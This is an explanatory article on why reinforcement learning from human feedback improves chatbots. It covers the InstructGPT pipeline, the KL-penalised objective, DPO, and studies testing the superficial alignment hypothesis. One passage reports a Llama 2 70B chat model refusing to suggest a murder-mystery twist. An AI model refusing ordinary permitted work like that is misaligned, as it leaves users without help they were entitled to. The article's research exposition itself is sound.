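# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback improves chatbots: the competing explanations

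## What RLHF does and what needs explaining

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers train a second network on those choices to score any answer, then adjust the language model until its answers score higher. Researchers used the method on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to text. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and named RLHF as its training method.

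People usually prefer a chatbot trained with RLHF to the model it started from, but the reason is much less settled. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook by a researcher who has trained several open chat models, calls what RLHF gives a model the biggest question about the method and says it is still hard to answer. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because people are explaining different things. Chatbots are trained in several stages, and "better" can mean better than the raw text predictor, better than a model that only imitated good answers, or better than a model that learned from the same preferences by another method.

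### From text predictor to chatbot

RLHF starts with a base model, a language model that developers have trained only to predict text, mostly from the web. A base model continues documents. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example in which the base model GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity and the big bang. That is a reasonable guess at how a page of writing prompts would continue, but it doesn't help the person who asked.

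The standard recipe for turning a pretrained language model into a chatbot comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI study that produced the InstructGPT models. It adapts a pipeline that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built for summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The SFT model answers questions instead of extending them.

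Labellers then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. This is an efficient way to collect preference data, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The data are noisy, though, since two labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

A reward model turns the comparisons into a score. It is a network that reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs one number, *r(x, y)*. To fit it, developers need some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

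$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

A score gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of zero 50%. Fitting the model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so only the gaps between scores have meaning. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labellers' choices and tested them on others'. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the unseen labellers' choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. Both rates are close to the rate at which people agree with one another.

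Reinforcement learning is the last stage, and it involves no human labelling. The language model being trained, called the policy, generates an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT went through 256,000 such rounds on about 31,000 prompts.

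### The objective and its solution

Left to chase the score alone, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

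where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty. It takes the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference model does, averages this over the policy's own answers, and weights the result by β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The setting matters a good deal. Human ratings of InstructGPT were poor with β at 0 and poor with β at 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

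This objective has an exact optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), and Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Expanding the KL term shows that the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π\*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π = π\* maximizes the objective.

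Suppose a reference model gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are roughly 28%, 38% and 34%. With β = 0.5, they are roughly 7%, 27% and 66%, so the answer that was rarest becomes the most likely. An answer that the reference model gave zero probability would stay at zero whatever its score. In theory, then, RLHF reweights answers that the SFT model could already give, and several of the explanations start from this fact.

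The formula describes the optimal policy, though, and a real training run may not reach it. At InstructGPT's setting of β = 0.02, a score advantage of 1 would multiply an answer's odds by e⁵⁰, a number with 22 digits. A run of 256,000 rounds presumably ends well short of that. What the policy learns during the run depends on which answers it happens to sample and how the network generalises from them, which the formula doesn't account for.

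Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same equation as belief updating. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and training approximates the posterior. They argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about the procedure, because the solution to reward maximisation without the penalty is a degenerate distribution.

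Two other methods have much the same goal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, solves the formula above for the reward. This gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels out of the Bradley-Terry comparison. Developers can then train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the penalty, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, because the reference model is part of the loss. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, with no further training of the policy.

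### InstructGPT, arm by arm

RLHF became the default because Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The prompts came from real customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

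That headline result leaves out the intermediate models. The study had four arms: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prompt of worked examples before each request, the SFT model, and the model after RLHF. Labellers rated each arm higher than the one before. The table shows what the paper reports for each arm, drawing on OpenAI's announcement of the models for two rows.

| | Plain GPT-3 | Prompted GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF (InstructGPT) |
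|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often labellers preferred 175B InstructGPT to this arm at 175B | 85 ± 3% | 71 ± 4% | 73.4 ± 2% | – |
| Answers both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions (175B) | 25% | – | 27% | 69% |
| Answers with invented facts, on tasks that supply the facts (all sizes) | 41% | – | 8% | 17% |
| Answers appropriate for a customer assistant (all sizes) | 81% | – | 88% | 90% |
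| Reading comprehension on DROP, F1 score, no examples in prompt (175B) | 27.5 | – | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| The same, with examples in prompt (175B) | 35.3 | – | 35.9 | 33.3 |

The ranking of the models is better established than the size of the gaps between them. InstructGPT beat prompted GPT-3 71% of the time and the SFT model 73% of the time, although the SFT model was the stronger opponent. The confidence intervals overlap, so these results don't contradict the ranking, but subtracting one win rate from another doesn't measure how much a training stage contributed.

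Each step still needs its own explanation. Prompting doesn't change the network's parameters, so whatever a good prompt recovers was already in the plain model, which lacked only a cue to produce it. The SFT step adds 13,000 demonstrations, and their content seems to matter more than their number. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, and both models did worse than the SFT model on customers' prompts. FLAN and T0 are weighted towards questions with short, checkable answers, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

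The DROP rows show that a falling score may not mean a loss of reading comprehension. With no examples in the prompt, fine-tuning lowers GPT-3's score by almost half, but with examples, most of that loss disappears. The fine-tuned models probably phrase their answers in a way that this scoring penalises until the prompt shows them what form to use.

The step from SFT to RLHF is the strangest of the three. Nearly all of the gain on TruthfulQA came at this step, though its size varied with the prompt. When the prompt asked for "I have no comment" in cases of doubt, the score rose only from 21% to 32%. But according to OpenAI, invented facts more than doubled between SFT and RLHF, while labellers liked the answers better. The InstructGPT paper gives an even higher rate of invented facts for InstructGPT, 21%. One possible reason for the increase is that a model that writes very little has few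 chances to invent anything. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their SFT model gave very short or degenerate answers on a different test, where it was the least toxic and also the least preferred. Whatever the cause, an adequate explanation of RLHF has to cover a rise in preference, a rise in truthfulness on one test and a rise in fabrication on another.

OpenAI interpreted RLHF at the time as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that the procedure used under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and so had little room to teach new ones. The paper reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for RLHF, against 3,640 for GPT-3, which is consistent with the compute percentage. The argument is only suggestive, because a small amount of compute and data limits how much a stage can teach but doesn't show what it taught, and the 2% figure covers SFT and RLHF together.

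### Three comparisons that often get mixed up

Most users have in mind the comparison between a base model and a chatbot, which is also the easiest to run because several companies release both versions of a model. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because the chatbot has also gone through SFT and often much else, and a difference in behaviour could come from any of these stages or from their combination. Lambert compares Llama 3.1 405B Base with the chat model Tülu 3 405B. The base model correctly completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 but then continues with fragments of web text, while the chat model gives the name and dates and stops. Lambert credits the change to post-training as a whole, meaning everything developers do after the main run of training on text prediction.

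In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 on forecasting tasks. They found that post-training made forecasts of growing epidemics worse once the growth broke off. They note that their contrast "bundles RLHF with broader post-training", so the finding can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

Post-training has also come to include more methods since 2022. Lambert describes it as three kinds of optimisation: SFT, which teaches format and basic instruction-following; preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF and DPO; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned reward model with an objective check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards now drives much of the progress on reasoning, and reinforcement learning is taking a growing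 share of the compute. DeepSeek's R1, the model that popularised the method, was trained with 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. RLHF is still used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, warmth and judgement about what a user wanted. RLHF may therefore have little to do with a 2026 chatbot's ability to solve problems that its base model fails.

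Comparisons with a base model can also exaggerate the benefit of RLHF, because a base model performs poorly without a suitable prompt, as the gap between plain and prompted GPT-3 shows. The InstructGPT researchers worried that their test prompts, which customers had written for instruction-following models, were unfair to GPT-3. They repeated the evaluation on prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

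To judge RLHF itself, the relevant comparison is between an SFT model and an RLHF model. Both have seen demonstrations and answer in the right format, but only the RLHF model has gone on to learn from preferences. Ideally, the SFT model is the exact checkpoint from which RLHF began, but in the InstructGPT study it was not. The SFT model used for comparison trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes, while the RLHF runs started from a model that had made two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The final InstructGPT models also kept mixing in pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The researchers found that the choice of starting model made little difference, so the main result is probably safe, but the models compared differ in more than RLHF.

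Stiennon and colleagues come closer on the narrower task of summarising Reddit posts. Their supervised models served both as the baseline and as the starting point for reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that human judges preferred the supervised model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 43% of the time, and the RLHF model's 61% of the time. So the judges slightly favoured the human summaries over those of the model trained to imitate them, as one might expect, but favoured the RLHF model's summaries over the human ones. That is hard to explain, at least for summaries, if RLHF only improves the model's imitation of human writing.

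Offline and online preference training differ in where the answers they learn from come from. Offline training, such as DPO in its basic form, uses a fixed dataset of answer pairs. Online training, such as PPO, has the current policy produce new answers during training and scores them. If both start from the same reference model and use the same comparisons, they have the same ideal solution in theory, so a lasting gap between them would have to come from how each method tries to reach it. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. InstructGPT provides no evidence on this comparison because it did not test offline preference training.

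### The competing explanations

Much of the apparent conflict among explanations of RLHF eases once each one has a comparison attached.

- The format-and-style account says that training after pretraining mostly teaches a model how to present what it already knows (its best-known form is the superficial alignment hypothesis), and it is aimed at the gap between base model and chatbot.
- A more suspicious account says that RLHF makes answers look better to judges by more than it makes them better, which concerns SFT against RLHF wherever human preference is the measure.
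- Base models can write in the voice of almost anyone, and on the character account post-training selects one helpful assistant from that crowd; this again addresses base model against chatbot.
- Sharpening and reward tilting both describe probability moving onto good answers that the model could already give, guided by the model's own likelihoods in the one case and by an outside reward in the other, and their main target is SFT against RLHF.
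- Learning from the model's own answers, mistakes included, may correct errors that a fixed dataset never contains, which would explain an advantage of online over offline training and perhaps part of the advantage of RLHF over SFT.
- The learned-judge account starts from the idea that recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one (the generation-verification gap), so that a reward model fitted to limited comparisons can usefully score unlimited new answers; it is meant to explain both why online training might beat offline and why RLHF beats SFT.

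## Format and style as what is learned

The simplest explanation of how a chatbot differs from a base model is that the chatbot has learned how to present its answers. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this idea its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (here, all the training that follows) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

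A base model might continue a page in many ways, and the continuations that read like a helpful reply form one such "subdistribution". If the hypothesis is right, later training teaches the model to answer from that subdistribution, and the content of the answers was already available in the base model.

The hypothesis is that a model's abilities come from pretraining and that later training only selects a format. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that later training does more than select a format. For instance, it might get the model to work through a problem before answering. Most of the dispute is about whether later training supplies only format, but much of the evidence concerns only where the abilities came from.

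### A thousand examples

If later training only selects a format, a small number of examples should be enough to show the model which one. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference data and no reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the researchers kept the answers similar in style. From Stack Exchange, for example, they dropped answers that were short, were written in the first person or relied on other people's replies.

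Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which the researchers built by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples from another source. This comparison is the best controlled, because both models had the same pretraining. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, but simply adding more examples did little.

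The LIMA experiment doesn't measure what RLHF adds to SFT, because Zhou and colleagues did not apply RLHF to LLaMA 65B or to LIMA itself. LIMA's win over DaVinci003 looks like imitation beating RLHF, but DaVinci003 started from a different base model. So did Claude and GPT-4, which both learned from preferences and beat LIMA more often than not. The experiment does support the view that a strong base model needs few demonstrations to become a decent chatbot. It doesn't explain why InstructGPT's labellers preferred the RLHF model to an SFT model that already answered in roughly the right format.

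One detail of LIMA's training hints at a role for preferences. As training went on, the model's ability to predict held-out example answers did not track the quality of its own answers. The researchers therefore picked the final checkpoint by hand, judging the quality of each version's answers to 50 development prompts. RLHF applies the same kind of judgement on a much larger scale.

### Which words change

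LIMA's evidence is indirect, because it shows how little training is enough without showing what the training changes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change itself, one token at a time. (A token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces in a single step.)

They gave a question to Llama-2-7b-chat, which has been through both SFT and RLHF, and recorded the answer it produced by always choosing its most likely token. At each position in the answer, they then gave the base model the question and the chat model's answer up to that point, and checked where the base model ranked the chat model's next token. They called a position "unshifted" if the base model ranked that token first, "marginal" if it ranked it second or third, and "shifted" if it ranked it lower.

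Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The rest were mostly matters of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot", or the start of "Remember" in a closing reminder. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the chat model named the Chihuahua and gave its weight and length, and most of those words were also the base model's top choice. The two models differed mostly at the start of an answer. By about the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average within the base model's top five, and by the end of an answer the base model often gave it a probability close to 1.

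This is good evidence that the base model has the relevant facts, and that an opening in the right style can elicit them. But the test helps the base model a lot by having it continue, at every step, an answer that the chat model has begun well. If the two models agreed on each token with a probability of 77.7%, independently of the others, the base model's chance of producing the same first 20 tokens on its own would be about 0.6%. In reality, the disagreements come early, where they most affect the rest of the answer. A small share of tokens can also matter a great deal, since changing the single token "can" to "cannot" can turn compliance into a refusal.

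This count also can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. Lin and colleagues repeated it on two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models whose tuned versions had been through SFT only. Between 5% and 8% of tokens shifted in all three pairs, and many of the shifted words were the same. Either RLHF adds little beyond SFT, or it adds something the count doesn't measure. The second seems more likely, because people strongly preferred InstructGPT to its SFT version.

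### Getting a chatbot's answers by prompting

If a base model needs only the right opening, a prompt might supply it. The same researchers wrote such a prompt, called URIAL. It contains a general description of a helpful, honest assistant, followed by three questions with example answers. The questions are about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers begin with a friendly acknowledgement, use a numbered list where one fits, and end with a summary. In the answer to the torture question, the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests better ways to deal with the theft. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same whatever the user asks.

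GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement on 800 ordinary prompts, and ChatGPT scored safety on 200 hostile ones. Averaged over the six qualities, Llama 2 7B scored 2.90 with a bare template around the question and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for the chat version. Stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than after fine-tuning. Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 as a chat model, and Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 after Mistral's own SFT. Some of this difference may come from damage done by fine-tuning. The 70B chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, and Mistral's fine-tuned model denied that Facebook had changed its name, although the base model with URIAL answered the same question correctly.

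An ordinary prompt with three plainly written examples raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18. When Lin and colleagues instead showed the base model the answers to the three most similar questions in a collection of 800,000, it scored 3.72, still well below its score with URIAL, whose examples are fixed and mostly irrelevant. So how the examples are written seems to matter more than their subject, although URIAL's description of the assistant must account for some of its advantage.

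But the researchers modelled URIAL's style on ChatGPT and similar systems, which they noticed often answer in lists, "presumably" because of the human feedback in their training. The prompt therefore shows that a base model can write in the style people like once somebody has identified it. RLHF may be one way developers identified it.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) set a harder test in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, which also studies whether alignment makes answers less varied. They tried to reproduce a particular chat model's answers from its base model, reasoning that if a prompt in ordinary language can consistently evoke a capacity, the model already has it.

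They worked with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using 434 questions on disputed subjects from a dataset called ConflictingQA and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's collection. They tried prompts that gave the base model increasing amounts of help:

- URIAL as Lin and colleagues wrote it.
- The three most similar questions in the dataset, each with the chat model's answer ("similar questions" in the table below).
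- URIAL's three questions with the chat model's answers, plus a GPT-4 summary of the chat model's answer to the very question at hand ("summary").

To compare two answers, the researchers reduced each to its set of word stems and divided the number of stems they shared by the number that appeared in either. Two answers with 100 stems each and 50 in common would score 0.33. Because a chat model's answers to the same question vary, the researchers used the average similarity between those answers as the target. With the summary prompt, the closest of five answers from Llama 2 scored 0.33 on the LIMA questions, against a target of 0.34. On ConflictingQA, it scored 0.31 against a target of 0.36.

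The table gives the results on ConflictingQA, with GPT-4 scoring quality from 1 to 5.

| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Factuality | Depth | Average words | Similarity to chat answers (closest of five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 2.21 | 2.30 | 1.49 | 37 | 0.11 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.18 | 201 | 0.24 |
| Base model, similar questions | 4.41 | 4.02 | 4.00 | 321 | 0.27 |
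| Base model, summary | 4.38 | 4.09 | 3.99 | 315 | 0.31 |
| Chat model | 4.78 | 4.26 | 4.48 | 410 | 0.36 (average with itself) |

Lake and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods capture the useful part of what a base model can do but do not extend it. The similarity figures support this less strongly than they seem to, because the target is an average while the base model's score is its best of five attempts. The base model's average on ConflictingQA with the summary prompt was 0.25. The researchers defend using the best score by saying that a prompted base model will naturally vary more, and that they wanted to know whether any of its answers came close. That is reasonable for testing what the model can do at all, but a chatbot has to give good answers reliably.

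The summary prompt also contains much of the content that the base model is supposed to supply. Without the summary, the best score on ConflictingQA was 0.27. Mistral Instruct, a chat model with a different base model, scored 0.25 when its answers were compared with those of Llama 2 Chat. A score in this range may reflect little more than two assistants discussing the same subject.

On these questions, no prompt fully made up for the chat model's training. URIAL closed about 70% of the gap in helpfulness scores between the base model and the chat model, and the best prompt closed about 86%. The largest remaining gap was in depth. Length could explain part of what remains, since judges often reward longer answers and the chat model wrote about 90 words more than the base model did with the best prompt.

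The gap between a prompted base model and a chat model depends a good deal on the test. Using the same base model and URIAL prompt, Lin and colleagues found that the base model slightly beat the chat model on helpfulness (4.22 to 4.10), while Lake and colleagues found that it lost (4.00 to 4.78). The two studies used different questions and different ways of sampling answers. Any single figure is therefore weak evidence of how much of a chatbot's performance a prompt can recover.

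### What the last layer can do

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part of alignment by isolating it inside the network. A language model's earlier layers turn the text so far into a vector *f(x)*, a long list of numbers. A final linear layer *W* then turns the vector into a score for every possible next token, given by *W f(x)*.

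The researchers froze the base model and added a correction to its final layer, so that the scores became *(W + ΔW) f(x)*. They trained only this correction, to match the chat model's next-token probabilities. The modified model can choose different words given the same vector *f(x)*, but it can't change how the earlier layers compute that vector. Chen and colleagues call what the correction captures "superficial knowledge".

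| | Base model | Base model with new final layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on Toxigen, Llama 2 7B (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests from AdvBench, 7B (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| School maths problems (GSM), 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| The same, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
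| The same, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

For safety and toxicity, the correction was enough by itself. That makes sense, because a refusal needs little more than a familiar opening and can be much the same whatever the request. But learning the helpful format doesn't by itself teach a model to refuse. Fine-tuning the 7B base model on LIMA's examples, only 13 of which deal with toxic or malicious requests, worsened its score on harmful requests from 0.66 to 0.84.

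In mathematics, the correction recovered a little over half of the chat model's gain. One example shows how it helped and where it fell short. The problem asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new final layer, it found the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model reached the correct total of $694. The change of format had replaced a misunderstanding of the problem with an addition error, which for the user is a real improvement in reasoning.

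The shortfall on TruthfulQA is less consistent, at 16 points in the 13B model but only 2 points in the 7B model. Chen and colleagues' result raises the possibility that a large gain on this test can come from changing which of its likely next words the network picks, without changing how it represents the question. This may also explain InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA, almost all of which came with RLHF, but Chen and colleagues studied other models and did not separate RLHF from SFT.

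The interpretation of this study depends heavily on what "superficial" means. A network's last vector may contain signs of several different answers, and a new final layer could change which of them comes out. That would change the content of the answer, even though the change happened in the last layer. The experiment sets a limit on how much of the network has to change, but it doesn't establish whether the change is one of style.

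### Reasoning keeps improving after format has settled

A stronger challenge comes from tasks with answers that can be marked right or wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 to as many as 10,000. The tasks were school mathematics, coding, instruction-following and "multihop" questions, which need two facts in sequence. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, *P ∝ D^(1/b)*, so each tenfold increase in data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor, at least over the range the researchers tested. If a model needed only a few examples, accuracy would have risen quickly and then flattened.

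GPT-4o sorted wrong answers from Llama 3 models by type of error to show what was improving. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training data grew to the full sets of 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,700 multihop questions.

They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. On mathematics, the LIMA version got 14.7% of the problems right and the task version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the answers using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the task version 0.24% of the time. On multihop questions the judge did favour the more accurate model, but the mathematics result is still a serious problem for the evidence from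 LIMA and URIAL, much of which consists of judges' opinions of open-ended answers. If a judge can prefer mostly wrong answers on questions that have a correct answer, its preferences can't show that two models are equally capable.

Raghavendra and colleagues also challenge the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after the knowledge cutoff of Llama 3 8B and wrote questions that depended on them. Given the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of the multihop questions, while a version that had first practised multihop reasoning on older facts answered 71%. After fine-tuning on the events themselves, the two versions answered 37% and 55%. Later training can therefore add facts and make a model better at using facts it has just received. This refutes the claim that a model learns everything in pretraining, but not necessarily the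 weaker claim by Zhou and colleagues that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

The rising curves are harder to interpret. They show that 100 or 1,000 examples aren't enough to get the best out of a model on these tasks, but not that the additional examples taught a new ability. A base model that solves a type of problem occasionally might need thousands of examples before it does so reliably. The study covers only SFT, and the researchers list the contribution of RLHF as an open question.

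### Elicitation without "superficial"

In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert accepts that abilities mostly come from pretraining but rejects the conclusion that later training is therefore shallow. He describes post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model" and compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. He gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, an open chat model he worked on, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between its first two versions with most of the pretraining unchanged.

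Lambert thinks LIMA got an important intuition right for the wrong reasons. He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but that those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. His main evidence is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A base model trained this way starts to write out long chains of reasoning and then scores higher on a wide range of other reasoning tests. Writing out the reasoning changes which problems the model can solve, as the bakery example also showed on a small scale, so although it could be called a format, the distinction between style and substance is of little use here.

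The opposing view is that post-training teaches specific skills. Lambert mentions OpenMathInstruct 2, where performance kept improving up to 14.3 million training examples. He replies that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can now take a model well past that level. He takes this efficiency as a sign that the behaviour was already latent in the model.

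That inference is plausible but not conclusive, because an efficient method could also be good at teaching new things. Lambert concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and says it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. Under that assumption, almost any improvement counts as elicitation, which makes the account hard to test. The account also covers much more than RLHF, and Lambert's best examples come from training with verifiable rewards.

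### Superficiality measured in kilobytes

By this point the two sides were partly arguing about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining it by how much information someone would have to add to a pretrained model to make it perform a task well, measured as the length of a computer program.

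A task, in their sense, is a set of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of task *T* at performance level *δ* is the length of the shortest program that scores at least *δ* on it:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

The complexity given a model, *C(T_δ | θ)*, is the same except that the program may use the model's weights *θ* without counting them towards its length.

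The running example is school mathematics, with problems such as "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?" An output scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. To get 90% of such problems right from scratch, a program would have to interpret English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. With access to a good language model, the program might only need to load the model, put a short prompt in front of each problem and print the answer. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

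Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones and treated their lengths as upper limits. Each program contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples with the code to train on them, or a small set of additional weights. LIMA's thousand examples and URIAL's prompt can therefore be compared by program length. In their experiments, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and additional weights at the longest.

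The programs were very short compared with the models' pretraining data, which came to terabytes. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, the three base models got between 2.6% and 29.6% right without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and a program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

This lets Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra's rising curves. Since the performance level is part of the definition, a task can require little information at 78% and a great deal at 95%, and the second result doesn't refute a hypothesis about the first. Even their longest programs could not improve much on 78.4%, which suggests that the remaining gain may need considerably more information. They also object to Chen's measure because they see no reason why superficial changes should be confined to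 the final layer. On GSM8K with Olmo 3 7B, a new final layer was neither short nor accurate compared with their other programs.

The reply supports its hypothesis, but that hypothesis differs from the original. Zhou and colleagues said that later training teaches a format, whereas the new hypothesis is only that adaptation requires little information, whatever that information does. A 545-byte program that raises a model's mathematics score from under 30% to 72% might be fixing the format of the answer, prompting the model to reason in steps, or both. The result therefore strongly supports the claim that pretraining supplies the abilities, but it doesn't settle whether later training teaches only format, so Lambert could accept every number in the paper.

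The measure can also be used to describe more precisely what post-training changes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared checkpoints with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training. With Olmo 3 7B, the best score they could reach on GSM8K was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% after pretraining, but the higher score took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). With SmolLM3, a smaller model, scores levelled off only when programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly changed the scores. Pretraining had therefore made good performance possible, and post-training made it reachable with a much shorter program.

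Post-training also raised the maximum score. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on a test of instruction-following, so post-training did more than make the same performance easier to reach. Some of the gain may come from training on these two tasks, since both models' post-training data included the tasks' training data. The comparison also treats post-training as a single step, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

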